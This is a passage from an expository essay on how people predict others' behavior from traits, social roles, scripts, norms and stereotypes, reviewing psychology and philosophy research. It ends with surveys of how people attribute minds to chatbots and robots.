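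Averaging doesn't help someone who needs to know what Clara will do this afternoon. According to Romero (2025), Doris now argues that because effects in psychology are usually small to moderate, we can't reasonably expect traits to have a large influence on behavior. That seems right about single acts. If we know only that Clara is helpful and predict that she will help, we will be right 65% of the time. If half of the passers-by in the experiment had been in a hurry, someone who knew which half could have predicted whether each one would stop and been right about three times in four. But psychologists design such experiments to make one feature of the situation matter, and an ordinary afternoon may have no such feature.

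### The quiz experiment

The prediction about Clara also assumes that we already know what she is like. If we have seen her help only once, the chance that she is one of the helpful people rises from 50% to 65%, and the chance that she will help next time rises from 50% to just 54.5%.

People often draw much stronger conclusions from a single observation than it supports. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues randomly assigned participants to be questioners or contestants in a quiz. The questioners made up difficult questions, so they knew the answers and the contestants often didn't. Observers still rated the questioners as more intelligent. This is an example of the correspondence bias, or fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to explain behavior by a person's lasting characteristics even when the situation explains it as well or better.

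The bias gets weaker when experimenters draw participants' attention to the situation, for example by pointing out the questioner's advantage. It returns if participants have to do something else at the same time, even when they have the same information. Westra takes this to mean that people infer traits easily but need effort to correct those inferences. The bias is also weaker after a task that encourages participants to take another person's perspective. Like the research on ulterior motives, this suggests that people consider someone's mind when they judge that person's character.

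Harman (2009), in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, says social psychologists have shown that trait attributions are generally inaccurate because people ignore the situation. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that this error is as common in everyday life as in experiments. The quiz gives this doubt some support, since the observers were judging strangers in a situation that Ross had designed to mislead them.

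### Koreans, Americans and Japanese

Most of the early research on the bias used American participants. Norenzayan, Choi and Nisbett, in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Inference*, asked whether Koreans rely less on traits or only pay more attention to situations. For example, they told 197 Korean and American students that person A had been more helpful than person B, and asked how likely A was to be more helpful again. The two groups made equally strong predictions overall.

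The students did differ in how they treated averages. Some of them had to use A's and B's average behavior on twenty occasions to predict their averages on another twenty. The Americans were more confident about this than about single occasions, but the Koreans were not. The Americans were right to be more confident. In the office example, if A helps once when B doesn't, A has a 59% chance of being the more helpful one the next time they differ. If A helps more often over twenty occasions, A has a 76% chance of also helping more often over the next twenty, leaving out ties. But Norenzayan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Americans overestimated how well traits predict behavior.

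In a second study, 58 participants were also told about the situation. In one story, Jim gives a stranger a quarter for a phone call. Later a teenager asks him for a dollar for the bus, but Jim has only one dollar and would miss an important meeting if he gave it away. In the other version, Jim has plenty of money and no meeting. Across six such stories, participants gave the person a 30% chance of acting in character when the situation discouraged it and a 78% chance when the situation made it easy. So participants paid a lot of attention to the situation when it was this obvious.

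Some participants first had to estimate how many people out of 100 would do the same thing in that situation. This made the Koreans rely more on the situation when they predicted what Jim would do, but had no effect on the Americans. In a third study, Koreans also agreed more than Americans that personality can change.

Studies of spontaneous inferences are less consistent. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Spontaneous Trait and Situation Inferences* (Shimizu and Uleman, 2019) found that European Americans inferred traits more than situations, while Japanese and Asian Americans inferred both about equally. *Spontaneous Trait Inference Is Culture-Specific* reports clear evidence of trait inference in European Americans and none in Asian Americans. Yet the meta-analysis by Bott and colleagues found no clear difference between individualist and more collectivist cultures. The evidence that cultures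 differ is stronger for how much people think about situations than for how much they think about traits. This fits pluralism because it suggests that predicting from situations is a separate method, which people can use more or less without changing how they use traits.

### What close acquaintances know

Westra distinguishes situationism, a claim about whether broad traits exist, from "attributional skepticism", the claim that our everyday judgments about traits are unreliable. Even if everyone had broad traits and psychologists could measure them, the rest of us might still be bad at telling who has which traits. Westra thinks both claims are wrong. He thinks the evidence for attributional skepticism comes from experiments whose conditions would stop anyone from judging well, and he compares them to an eye exam in the dark.

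A fairer test would use people who know each other. Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones combined studies of 44,178 people whom others had rated on personality questionnaires. The raters agreed best with each other, and with the person's own ratings, when they were the person's spouse or dating partner. Relatives and friends came next, followed by colleagues and casual acquaintances. Knowing the person well helped most with traits that are hard to observe, such as agreeableness. Even strangers agreed fairly well about who was extraverted.

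People might agree about someone only because they share a stereotype, so their agreement doesn't prove they are accurate. But stereotypes would produce as much agreement among strangers as among friends. When researchers separated what raters knew about the particular person from what they assumed about people in general, only their knowledge of the person improved with longer acquaintance. A wife's opinion of her husband may come true because she keeps treating him accordingly, but that would not explain why his sister agrees with her.

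Situationists could reply, as the philosopher Jonathan Webber suggests, that close acquaintances may know only how someone behaves in particular situations. Westra answers that siblings and spouses see a person in different situations and still tend to agree. Their agreement is good evidence that they are noticing something broader than a habit specific to one setting. It is not conclusive, because both mostly see the person at home or among family, and the person may have told them both the same things about himself.

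Predictions of what later happens to people are better evidence, because they don't depend on agreement. For traits that people care about having, such as intelligence and creativity, other people's ratings predict some important outcomes better than a person's own ratings do. These outcomes include success at work and in education, depression, and satisfaction with relationships. Others' ratings predict specific acts less well, as we would expect from the office example.

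Westra thinks people become better judges of character by reading minds. In a study by Serena Chen, participants said how their romantic partner, a stereotypical person and someone less important to them would react to various situations, and then explained why. They mentioned psychological states more often when explaining their partner's behavior. Fiebich and Coltheart, who say that we often predict familiar people by association, might answer that Chen asked for explanations, which people may not think of when they predict. But the study counts against the idea that we stop thinking about people's minds once we know them well.

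### Eliminating traits

Situationists argue against traits much as Churchland argues against beliefs. They say that an everyday theory posits traits to explain what people do, but its predictions are poor and a science that uses other causes does better, so we should doubt that the traits exist. Pluralists therefore can't protect folk psychology from elimination just by showing that it relies on traits, because people might rely on traits that nobody has.

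Churchland's conclusion, however, is stronger than the situationists'. He thinks that there are probably no beliefs at all, whereas they say only that most people lack traits of a certain breadth. Doris and Stich call it misleading to describe situationism as the view that traits "do not exist", since people clearly differ in lasting ways and the dispute is over how to characterize those differences. Mischel also complained that readers had wrongly taken his book to mean that people show no consistencies. Someone who expects too much consistency from an honest friend is more like Ptolemy, who was wrong about real planets, than like the chemists who believed in phlogiston, which doesn't exist.

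The psychology that was supposed to replace traits also relies heavily on mental states. Mischel's later model of personality explains behavior by what people expect, value and plan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia identifies with familiar beliefs, desires and goals. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver made a similar point about a 1969 experiment in which participants heard a woman cry out after a crash in the next room. Of the participants who were alone, 70% helped, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Sabini and Silver think that participants who stayed seated were confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves. An observer doesn't need to consider these fears to predict that people will stay seated, but the situation affects people through what they think and feel. If Churchland is right, this explanation fails, as does the one that appeals to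 traits.

If people turned out not to have beliefs and desires, whether they could still have traits would depend on what traits are. Westra adopts the theory that a trait is a stable pattern in how often someone has certain mental states. For example, extraverts often have the goal of making new friends, so without goals there would be no extraversion as he understands it. But most researchers who work with the "Big Five", the most widely used set of personality traits, treat them as descriptive labels. If "Clara is helpful" means only that she helps more often than most people, it can be true whatever neuroscientists find in her brain. We can also use it to predict that she will help, though it doesn't explain why she does.

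The argument against traits therefore has a similar form to the argument against beliefs, but this parallel is a weak reason to think that people have no traits. The evidence gives good reason to distrust predictions of a single act from a broad trait, especially when we hardly know the person. If broad traits turned out to be rare, people could still use narrower ones and predict, for example, that Clara will help her colleagues when she isn't busy. Churchland's argument is against beliefs of every kind, so it would leave no narrower ones to attribute to her.

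## Predicting behavior from norms, social roles and scripts

Traits are a poor guide to what someone we hardly know will do on a single occasion, but social roles are often a good one. A customer who has never met her waiter can't tell whether he is generous or honest, yet she can predict most of what he will do at her table. Her prediction takes four steps:

1. She identifies the setting. She sees tables, menus and people eating, so she is in a restaurant.
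2. She assigns a role. The man with the apron and the notepad is a waiter.
3. She recalls what the role requires. Waiters take orders and bring people what they ordered.
4. She expects the act. If she orders the soup, he will bring it.

None of the steps mentions what the waiter believes or wants. Heidi Maibom, whose example this is, adds that the customer can be wrong about his mind and still predict correctly, as Andrews and colleagues recount. Suppose she thinks that he loves his job and admires the soup. In fact he is bored, thinks the soup tastes of dishwater and plans to resign on Friday, but he brings it anyway. A man at the next table who has guessed all of this makes the same prediction as she does. Only one of them read the waiter's mind correctly, so correct mindreading can't be what made both predictions come true. (Maibom allows that a waiter who dropped his role would be a different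 matter.)

Knowing a waiter's role also differs from noticing what waiters usually do. If the soup never comes, someone who had only noticed a pattern would trust it a little less, but a customer who knows the role keeps the rule and complains. She can also use a rule she has just heard, such as that the waiters here sing on birthdays. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"* (2013), rejects the assumption that people must either generalize about behavior or attribute beliefs and desires. Predicting from roles seems to fall between the two.

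### Restaurants and bakeries

A customer who knows only the waiter's role knows what the waiter will do but not when. A script adds the order of events. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson introduced scripts in the 1970s in their work on artificial intelligence, and their main example in 1977 was the restaurant. A reader who knows the restaurant script can follow a story that leaves most of it out. If Anna ordered soup and later left a tip, the reader assumes that someone brought the soup and that Anna ate it. Schank and Abelson also included "detour paths" for events from outside the script.

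José Luis Bermúdez brought scripts into the philosophical debate, as Eickers (2023) explains in *Scripts and Social Cognition*. He holds that in highly structured situations that people meet often, they coordinate through roles and routines without attributing mental states, and that they need other methods only when the situation is less standard. In Eickers's supporting example, you can't expect a stranger to give you the bread she is holding if you ask for it, but the same request works very well in a bakery. A belief-desire theorist can explain the difference, since the baker wants to sell bread and the stranger wants to keep hers, but most customers can get their bread without working this out.

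Eickers thinks Bermúdez underestimates scripts, because people can combine them and can have scripts for emotions and for particular people. You can combine the script for buying bread with the script for an angry customer to predict what an angry person in a bakery will do, such as complain about the wait. You might understand why your friend is struggling not to laugh during the minute of silence at a funeral because you know she has laughed at the wrong moment before.

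This makes scripts more useful, but it gives up the contrast Bermúdez wanted. Someone who applies a script for anger has attributed anger, even if she has not attributed a belief. "Script" may also become so broad that it covers any knowledge about people. If one friend's odd laughter is a script, it is hard to see what successful prediction would count against the view.

Emma Borg raises a different problem in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*. She argues that people need to attribute mental states to decide which behavioral rule applies. For example, an observer who is still learning the rules might see someone leave available food uneaten in an ordinary eating situation, and would have to decide whether to conclude something about such situations or only that this person isn't hungry. The problem is serious for rules that people must work out for themselves from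 behavior. It is less serious for many roles, because people mark them with uniforms, badges and counters so that strangers can recognize them.

### Cashiers, doctors and freelancers

Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger tested how quickly recognizing someone's social role affects what people expect in *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*. They had 300 adults read short stories a few words at a time, pressing a key to see the next words. In one story, you put a pack of gum and some money on a shop counter. Then either the cashier takes the money, the cashier takes the gum, or your friend takes the money, and whoever took it says "Thank you." Participants read these last words about 390 milliseconds faster when the cashier had taken the money than when the cashier had taken the gum, and about 450 milliseconds faster than when the friend had taken the money.

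Roles also affected what participants remembered. When someone without the role had done what the role-holder normally does, 30% of participants later said the role-holder had done it. When the role-holder had done it, only 9% named the wrong person.

So as participants read, they formed expectations that depended on who was acting. But they might have done so only because the words "cashier" and "money" often occur together. This would still be prediction without mindreading, though it would require much less than the four steps.

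In a second study, the researchers examined what people expect others to know. In one story, you are in a doctor's waiting room, and someone drinking coffee beside you says the coffee is probably making your stomach ulcer worse. Participants read the end of this remark about 160 milliseconds more slowly when the speaker was another patient than when it was the doctor. One of the study's two main differences was no longer reliable under the researchers' preregistered rule for excluding slow responses. Readers may have expected the doctor to know about your ulcer, which would mean they used a role to attribute a mental state, much as Westra says people use traits. Or they may have expected only that doctors, unlike strangers, talk about other people's ulcers.

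Two of these researchers, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025), have since proposed a general theory in *The Institutional Stance*. They argue that people have two equally powerful intuitive theories. People use the mentalistic stance to explain unconstrained behavior by unobservable mental states. With the institutional stance, they see people as occupying connected roles whose rules constrain what each person does. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham compare the institutional stance to a grammar because people can use it to build models of new groups and institutions.

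If pluralists are right, they can answer the argument that only beliefs and desires combine freely enough to cover new situations. Suppose you learn that in a new board game the tollkeeper collects a token from every traveler who crosses the bridge, except those with a red card. You can predict that the tollkeeper will let a traveler with a red card cross without collecting a token, even if you have never seen the game played. To predict whether a traveler without a red card will cross or take the long way around, you would have to consider what she wants.

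People can also weigh a role against a desire. Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents*, showed 50 adults a series of freelancers who each made four choices between tasks. Only two of the four possible tasks were part of the paid job. Participants then rated how much each freelancer cared about the job and liked each task. A freelancer who chooses painting over a paid microscope task might care little about the job, or might care about it but hate microscopes.

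The researchers compared the ratings with a model that infers both motives together by Bayes' rule. The model's estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.87, but counting how often the freelancer chose each task did at least as well (0.92). Many different cases have the same count, however, and within most groups of such cases, the Bayesian model still predicted which ratings would be higher. The researchers conclude that people mix low-effort strategies with more structured ones. Since participants had to rate the freelancers' likes and dislikes, the experiment can't show whether people consider a waiter's likes and dislikes when they order soup.

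### Where Maxi is supposed to look

Studies of children also test whether people can predict from rules without attributing beliefs. Clément, Bernard and Kaufmann (2011), in *Social cognition is not reducible to theory of mind*, gave three- and four-year-olds versions of the false-belief task, some of which included a rule. Three-year-olds, who usually fail the task, did significantly better when the story about a moved object included a rule. In a second study, three-year-olds worked out a rule from a social situation and used it to predict what a character would do.

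If chocolate belongs in the cupboard in Maxi's family, a child can predict that Maxi will look there because he is supposed to. Clément and colleagues conclude that reasoning about rules might not require mindreading. But the rule could also have helped the children work out what the character thought, and they would have given the same answer either way.

A different story could show how a child predicts where Maxi will look for his chocolate. In this story, Maxi breaks the rule that chocolate goes in the cupboard by hiding his under his pillow, and his mother moves it to the refrigerator while he is out. A child who relies on the rule will say the cupboard, one who considers Maxi's belief will say under the pillow, and one who considers only where the chocolate is will say the refrigerator.

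According to Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013), even very young children follow arbitrary conventions, understand that these hold only in certain contexts, and protest when someone else breaks them. Psychologists disagree about how this understanding of norms relates to mindreading. Kaufmann and Clement argue that people could not reason about minds at all without a "naive sociology", a system of social inferences. *Including Deontic Reasoning as Fundamental to Theory of Mind* (2008) instead presents reasoning about obligations and reasoning about beliefs and desires as inseparable parts of children's understanding that both develop early.

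### A gown at graduation and in a café

Norms also affect which mental states people attribute. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, point out that it would be odd to see a graduation speaker in a billowy black gown and think that she must love such gowns. If she wore the gown to a café, we might well wonder whether she wanted to look scholarly or had mistaken the day.

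Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose one person in 100 loves wearing gowns. Every speaker at graduation wears one, so the chance that a speaker in a gown loves gowns is still 1%. Now suppose gown lovers wear a gown on one café visit in 100, and other people on one in 100,000. The chance that someone in a gown at a café loves gowns is then (0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001), or about 91%.

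Uttich and Lombrozo used this idea to explain a puzzling result by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In Knobe's story, a company chairman starts a profitable program and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the program harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. Some philosophers concluded that moral judgment is built into our concept of intentional action. Uttich and Lombrozo thought participants learned more about the chairman's mind when he broke a norm than when he followed one.

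One experiment varied the norm while keeping the harm the same. The 300 students read about a program that had a 25% chance of harming the environment, and did harm it. Some read that the industry allowed programs with a risk below 45%, and others that the limit was 5%. Students thought it more appropriate to call the side effect intentional when the decision broke the standard. The same pattern appeared with a nonmoral convention about the color of a product. In another experiment, breaking a norm also led to stronger predictions about what the person would do in the future.

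A pluralist can use these findings to argue that mindreading adds little when people do what the norms require. The speaker wears a gown because of the norm, so observers learn almost nothing else about her from it. Since people usually follow norms, observers could often do without mindreading.

But the findings are also consistent with the view that mindreading is central, which Uttich and Lombrozo hold. They say that a norm gives people a reason to comply, which an observer can assume before anyone acts. On this view, the observer at graduation attributes a reason to the speaker but learns nothing new about it from the gown. The norm then works as traits do in Westra's account, by setting the observer's initial expectations about someone's mind. The experiments don't settle which view is right, because the students had to judge whether an act was intentional, and that question directs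 attention to the mind even when the act is ordinary.

### Why people are predictable

Predicting from norms works only if people mostly follow them. The philosopher Victoria McGeer thinks that folk psychology itself helps get people to do so. In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) compares folk psychology to chess. As a beginner learns to shape her own play by the game's rules and strategies, she comes to understand other players' moves. If her opponent moves a rook diagonally, she tells him that rooks don't move that way, rather than revising her theory of how he plays.

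On McGeer's "regulative view", people also apply shared norms to one another's thoughts, including norms about what to believe given the evidence, what to want, and what to do in light of both. If a friend says that it is pouring and that she hates getting wet, and then leaves her umbrella behind, we ask her what she is doing. Churchland's law, that people do what they believe will get them what they want, is then partly a standard that people hold each other to, and it predicts well because they have learned to meet it.

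McGeer argues that this explains the limits of our understanding of other people. We often misread people from unfamiliar cultures because they follow other norms. Most people also find autistic people as hard to understand as autistic people find them, which would be surprising if only one side lacked a skill. This is a good objection to theories that attribute the whole difficulty to autistic people. But simulation theorists could also explain it, because using one's own mind as a model of someone else's works badly for both people when their minds differ.

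We can also predict what squirrels will do, though nobody has taught them our norms. McGeer answers that any flexible animal that survives must roughly do what is rational given its needs. People add to this natural tendency by discussing norms and correcting one another. That seems reasonable, but McGeer thereby concedes that some of our success in predicting others doesn't depend on regulation.

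Zawidzki makes the broader claim that mindreading depends on mindshaping, which includes imitation, teaching, the enforcement of norms and other practices that make people think and act in similar ways. He argues that without mindshaping, mindreaders would have far too many possible beliefs and desires to choose from.

Pierre Jacob objects in *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* that we don't have to rule out every alternative before attributing a belief. We can trust our eyesight without being able to show that it is reliable, and a child can likewise be entitled to think that Sally has a false belief. Jacob's reply is convincing about when an attribution is justified, but it doesn't explain how the child arrives at the right one so quickly. Growing up among people who think alike may be part of the explanation.

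McGeer and Zawidzki also hold that attributing an attitude can help produce it. Peters, in *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, gives the example of Will, a cabinetmaker who wrongly believes that his teenage son Ron wants to become one too. Will gives Ron tools, teaches him to use them and praises his work. Ron enjoys the attention, practices a lot and eventually wants to be a cabinetmaker. Attributing traits can work the same way. A meta-analysis that Peters cites found that such self-fulfilling prophecies are real and occasionally powerful, but often moderate and short-lived. They are therefore unlikely to account for most of the conformity we rely on, and teaching and sanctions probably contribute more.

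Peters accepts that people shape minds but denies that shaping comes first. He argues that shaping and mindreading depend equally on each other. Ron's case supports both sides. Will changed his son Ron's desires after misreading them, so shaping someone doesn't always require reading him correctly. But if Ron had come to dread the workshop and Will couldn't tell, Will would probably have put him off cabinetmaking for good.

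### What the waiter must believe

One objection to predicting from norms without mindreading is that predictions from norms and roles may depend on beliefs and desires after all. A norm affects only people who know and care about it. A waiter brings the soup because he believes he is on duty and wants to keep his job. People may also want to comply for its own sake, since many find conforming to norms rewarding, according to *Mindshaping*, a review of Zawidzki's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

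As with John and Betty at the red light, this confuses what causes the act with what the predictor must represent. The waiter's beliefs and desires may well cause him to bring the soup, but to predict this the customer needs to represent only the restaurant, the waiter's role and what that role requires.

The same distinction limits what pluralists can conclude about children. According to *Human and nonhuman norms*, it is implausible that young children learn norms by working out what others believe the rules are, because young children are still poor at attributing beliefs. But a child who can't attribute beliefs may still have them, and may follow a rule because she believes it holds.

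A predictor does need to consider what causes conformity when that cause might be missing. If a town announces that drivers must stop for cyclists at a certain crossing starting Monday, a cyclist who arrives that morning would be wise to ask herself whether the oncoming driver has heard about the rule. After drivers have reliably stopped for a few months, she can cross without thinking about their beliefs.

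## Stereotypes and social categories, including the category of machines

A cyclist at a crossing may also look at who is driving. She might expect an elderly man in a small car to stop and a young man in a sports car to speed up, even though both have to follow the same rule. She is relying on stereotypes rather than norms. Pluralists count this as a way of predicting behavior without mindreading. But she may be mindreading if she expects the young man to speed up because she supposes that he wants to get past quickly and doesn't care much about cyclists.

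Westra points out in *Stereotypes, Theory of Mind, and the Action-Prediction Hierarchy* that Andrews presents stereotyping as a way to predict behavior without attributing beliefs and desires, but later writes that people who stereotype others also form expectations about their beliefs. Perhaps she thinks those beliefs come to mind by association, without any reasoning about them, but Westra thinks the connection between stereotypes and belief attribution is more systematic.

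### Warmth and competence

A stereotype can include almost anything about a group, such as its clothes, music or food. But according to the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002, most stereotypes center on two dimensions of character. Warmth covers traits such as friendliness, honesty and kindness, and competence covers traits such as intelligence, skill and confidence. Across many cultures, most stereotypes fall into one of four clusters. The table lists some groups that people typically place in each.

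| | High competence | Low competence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High warmth** | The white middle class in the United States | Elderly people, children, homemakers |
| **Low warmth** | Lawyers, politicians, professional women | Homeless people, drug addicts, welfare recipients |

Someone who learns only that a stranger is a lawyer can therefore expect her to be clever, confident and not very trustworthy, without remembering anything a lawyer has done. Sherman's *Stereotypes and Trait Inference* describes experiments that support this. When participants judged an unfamiliar group, they at first recalled what individual members had done, and relied on a general impression only once they knew more. When they judged a group of engineers, they never needed to recall anyone's behavior for traits in the engineer stereotype, but they did for other traits.

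People also tend to think that the traits in a stereotype come from a hidden nature that all members of the group share and can't change. Psychologists call this essentialism. People who believe most strongly that character is fixed are more likely to stereotype.

### From a category to a state of mind

Westra puts stereotypes at the top of his hierarchy, where they supply the traits that shape expectations about beliefs and desires. Suppose an observer thinks a businesswoman belongs to a group he stereotypes as greedy. He will expect her to have a strong desire for wealth, and so to be unwilling to give up her shares in a company. If she furrows her brow during a negotiation, he will therefore interpret it as reluctance, although she may only be thinking. Westra suggests that stereotypes about warmth mainly affect which intentions people attribute, while stereotypes about competence affect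 whether people attribute knowledge or false beliefs.

He supports this with studies in which people interpreted the same behavior differently depending on who they thought was doing it. In 1980 Sagar and Schofield showed sixth-graders pictures and descriptions of ambiguous acts, such as one student bumping into another in a hallway. The children rated the same acts as meaner and more threatening when the student doing them was Black. In another study, college students watched children in bulky snow jackets playing roughly, and rated the play as less aggressive if they had been told that both children were boys. Mock jurors find the same testimony less credible when it comes from a young child, and consider elderly witnesses' memories less accurate.

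Westra argues that if stereotyping were simply an alternative to mindreading, it would be hard to explain why it affects the intentions and beliefs people attribute. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the two never mix. But calling a shove mean isn't quite the same as attributing an intention to the person who shoved. In a similar study, children were more likely to think that a child picking up money was stealing it if the child was Black. Westra concedes that they may simply have associated race with wrongdoing. He finds this implausible, because children of that age do consider intentions when they judge whether someone is to blame, but he says ruling it out would take more research. The jurors are a clearer case, since whether a witness remembers correctly is a question about her mind. But they were asked that question, so the study can't show that people think about minds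 without being asked.

Fiebich and Coltheart give an example in which the pluralists' explanation seems sufficient. If we associate police officers in doughnut shops with eating doughnuts, we will expect the next officer who walks in to eat one. Adding that he wants a doughnut wouldn't change the prediction. If he walks in with his hand on his gun, the association no longer helps much, and we would have to consider what he wants.

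### One video and two sets of categories

According to Spaulding, people tend to project their own minds onto those who seem similar to them and to stereotype the rest. They can sort a face by age, gender and race within about a tenth of a second. Who seems similar depends on the context. Spaulding, for example, groups herself with other runners when hobbies matter and with other liberals when politics matters.

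She uses this to explain why the radio producer and the police officer disagreed about the video of Eric Garner's death. The producer, who is Black, probably identified with Garner, and the officer probably identified with the police. Each would have noticed different details and interpreted them in light of stories she already knew. Spaulding calls this only a sketch and says it is hard to know which details a particular viewer relied on. Such an explanation is also easy to fit to the result afterward. The two women were friends and the producer had worked in a correctional facility, so if they had agreed, we could have explained that by what they had in common.

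A 1954 study by Hastorf and Cantril is better evidence because it compared groups of viewers. Students from two rival universities watched a film of a football game between their teams and disagreed about which side had played dirty and how many fouls there had been. But they could have disagreed about the number of fouls without disagreeing about anyone's mind.

If Spaulding is right, simulation theory and theory theory each describe part of what people do, because projection is close to simulation and a stereotype is a generalization that could belong to a theory. Stereotyping may also simplify mindreading rather than replace it or simply inform it. According to research that Spaulding cites, people attribute simpler motives to outsiders and are less inclined to credit them with emotions such as pride and guilt. An observer who stereotypes a stranger may therefore still think about what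 the stranger wants, but only crudely.

### The garbage man who wins the quiz

Stereotypes might also affect which traits people infer from behavior. Wigboldus and colleagues tested this in 2003 with probe recognition, a task in which people read a sentence and then say whether a word appeared in it. People are slow to say that a trait word was missing when the sentence implied the trait. "Smart" slowed readers less after a sentence about a garbage man winning a science quiz than after one about a professor winning it. The stereotype of garbage men seemed to have kept some readers from inferring that he was smart.

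Mangels and Degner (2023), in *When the punk wishes you a great day, he still appears friendly*, set out to explain this effect and first tried to reproduce it. Most earlier studies had used six to fourteen sentences, so they wrote and pretested 33. In one, a bodybuilder, an old man or someone called Leslie, depending on the version, easily picks up a stack of boxes, which implies being strong. They ran four preregistered experiments with 1,004 participants. The table shows how many milliseconds longer participants took to reject the implied trait than an unrelated one.

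| Experiment | Participants | Person fits the trait | Neutral name | Person doesn't fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Many sentences, each shown once | 230 | 60 | 50 | 48 |
| 2. The same, with a time limit | 77 | 21 | 10 | 20 |
| 3. Few sentences, repeated | 227 | 90 | 72 | 45 |
| 4. Procedure of experiment 1 | 236 | 68 | 69 | 53 |
| 4. Procedure of experiment 3 | 234 | 84 | 67 | 67 |

Only the third experiment clearly found the predicted effect. It was small, and it was no longer reliable under six of the fifteen planned ways of handling unusually slow responses. The researchers suspected that repeating the sentences had made the stereotypes more noticeable, but the fourth experiment compared the two procedures directly and didn't confirm this. In the second experiment, stereotypes didn't reliably affect the main measure, which was how often participants wrongly said they had seen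 the trait word. By contrast, people inferred traits from behavior in all four experiments.

Mangels and Degner point out that the behavior in their sentences was unambiguous, unlike the bump in the hallway. A stereotype makes less difference when behavior is unambiguous, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose you think that 30% of punks are friendly, compared with 60% of other people. A punk rolls down his car window and wishes you a wonderful day, which friendly people are twenty times as likely to do as unfriendly ones. The chance that he is friendly rises to about 90%, compared with about 97% for someone who isn't a punk. If he had only nodded, which friendly people are 1.5 times as likely to do, the chances would be 39% and 69%, and the gap would still be 30 percentage points.

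The results are therefore compatible with Westra's account, in which a stereotype matters most when the behavior is ambiguous. But he had cited the garbage man experiment as evidence that stereotypes prevent us from drawing conclusions we would otherwise draw from behavior, and that evidence now looks weak. The experiments also don't help decide whether stereotypes work through mindreading, since all the implied words named traits.

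### When people know something about the individual

Other researchers have tested whether information about a person's character overrides a stereotype in implicit judgments, which they measure indirectly, for example by reaction times. *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* (2024) reports six such experiments. In the first, 205 participants read about two men, one much heavier than the other. Some also read that, contrary to a common stereotype, the heavier man was highly motivated and the thinner one was lazy. All the participants then sorted the men's pictures together with words for being motivated or lazy. Those who had read about the men's characters were faster when the pairings matched what they had read. It made no difference whether they were told that the heavier man's weight was due to overeating or to biology.

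This result doesn't clearly show that individual information overrides a stereotype, because participants who knew only the men's weights showed no reliable stereotype on the test. In later experiments with invented groups, information about individuals didn't shift the scores in the predicted direction. Earlier studies had found anything from almost complete reliance on the category to none. People rely on the category less when the individual information is strong evidence about the trait in question, and more when they can see signs of group membership.

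In one of Sherman's experiments, participants who were keeping an eight-digit number in mind paid more attention to behavior that contradicted a stereotype than to behavior that confirmed it. This makes sense if they could already get from the stereotype what the confirming behavior would teach them. But they were better at inferring traits from behavior that fit the stereotype. A person can therefore pay close attention to a surprising act without drawing the conclusion that would correct her stereotype.

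Here too, Westra expects people to make the effort when the other person matters to their plans, and to make it less often for someone they see as lower in status. He cites a study in which children at racially mixed schools, who could expect to cooperate with one another, were no more likely to attribute harmful intentions to a Black child than to a white one.

### Machines among other minds

People can categorize machines as they do strangers. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered survey of 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, such as a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of about half of these entities and rated each one from 0 to 100 on four qualities. Agency was the ability to make plans and exercise self-control, and experience was the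 ability to feel pain and pleasure. Moral agency was how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone and how much blame it would deserve for a bad outcome. Moral patiency was how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

| Quality | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Lowest of all | Adult human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy (22) | Cicero, which plays the game Diplomacy (39) | Rock (4) | 94 |
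| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner (5) | Jennie (17) | Plate (4) | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba (23) | Tesla's self-driving car (55) | Plate (9) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba (18) | Jennie (36) | Rock (12) | 95 |

Participants seem to have had a general idea of what machines are like. They rated every AI system as less capable of experience than an ant, and thought the chatbot ChatGPT could feel about as much as a rock. But they also distinguished between kinds of machine, rating the self-driving car about as morally responsible as a chimpanzee and far more so than the vacuum cleaner. Their ratings of agency did not differ reliably among the three chatbots in the survey.

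These differences between machines don't show that participants judged each system by its record. Few participants are likely to have played Diplomacy against Cicero, and they read a description of it as negotiating and using deceptive strategies. That description may be enough to explain why Cicero ranked first in agency.

How people rank a machine among other minds also depends on which ability they consider. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people rated ChatGPT's ability to think above that of infants and animals, but participants in the survey by Ladak and colleagues rated it below an ant in agency. Perhaps people think a chatbot can reason about a problem but can't set itself a goal.

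Thinking and experience are distinct from competence and warmth. A con artist can feel as much as anyone and have no warmth, and a chatbot can seem friendly to someone who is sure it feels nothing. So we can't tell from these ratings which of the four clusters people would put chatbots in.

### Companions, tools and machines

How others present a chatbot may affect which category people put it in. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments, which they presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. The experiments were about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These networks learn to predict text and usually get further training to act as assistants.

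In the first experiment, 470 people watched either no video or one of three videos of up to five minutes. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

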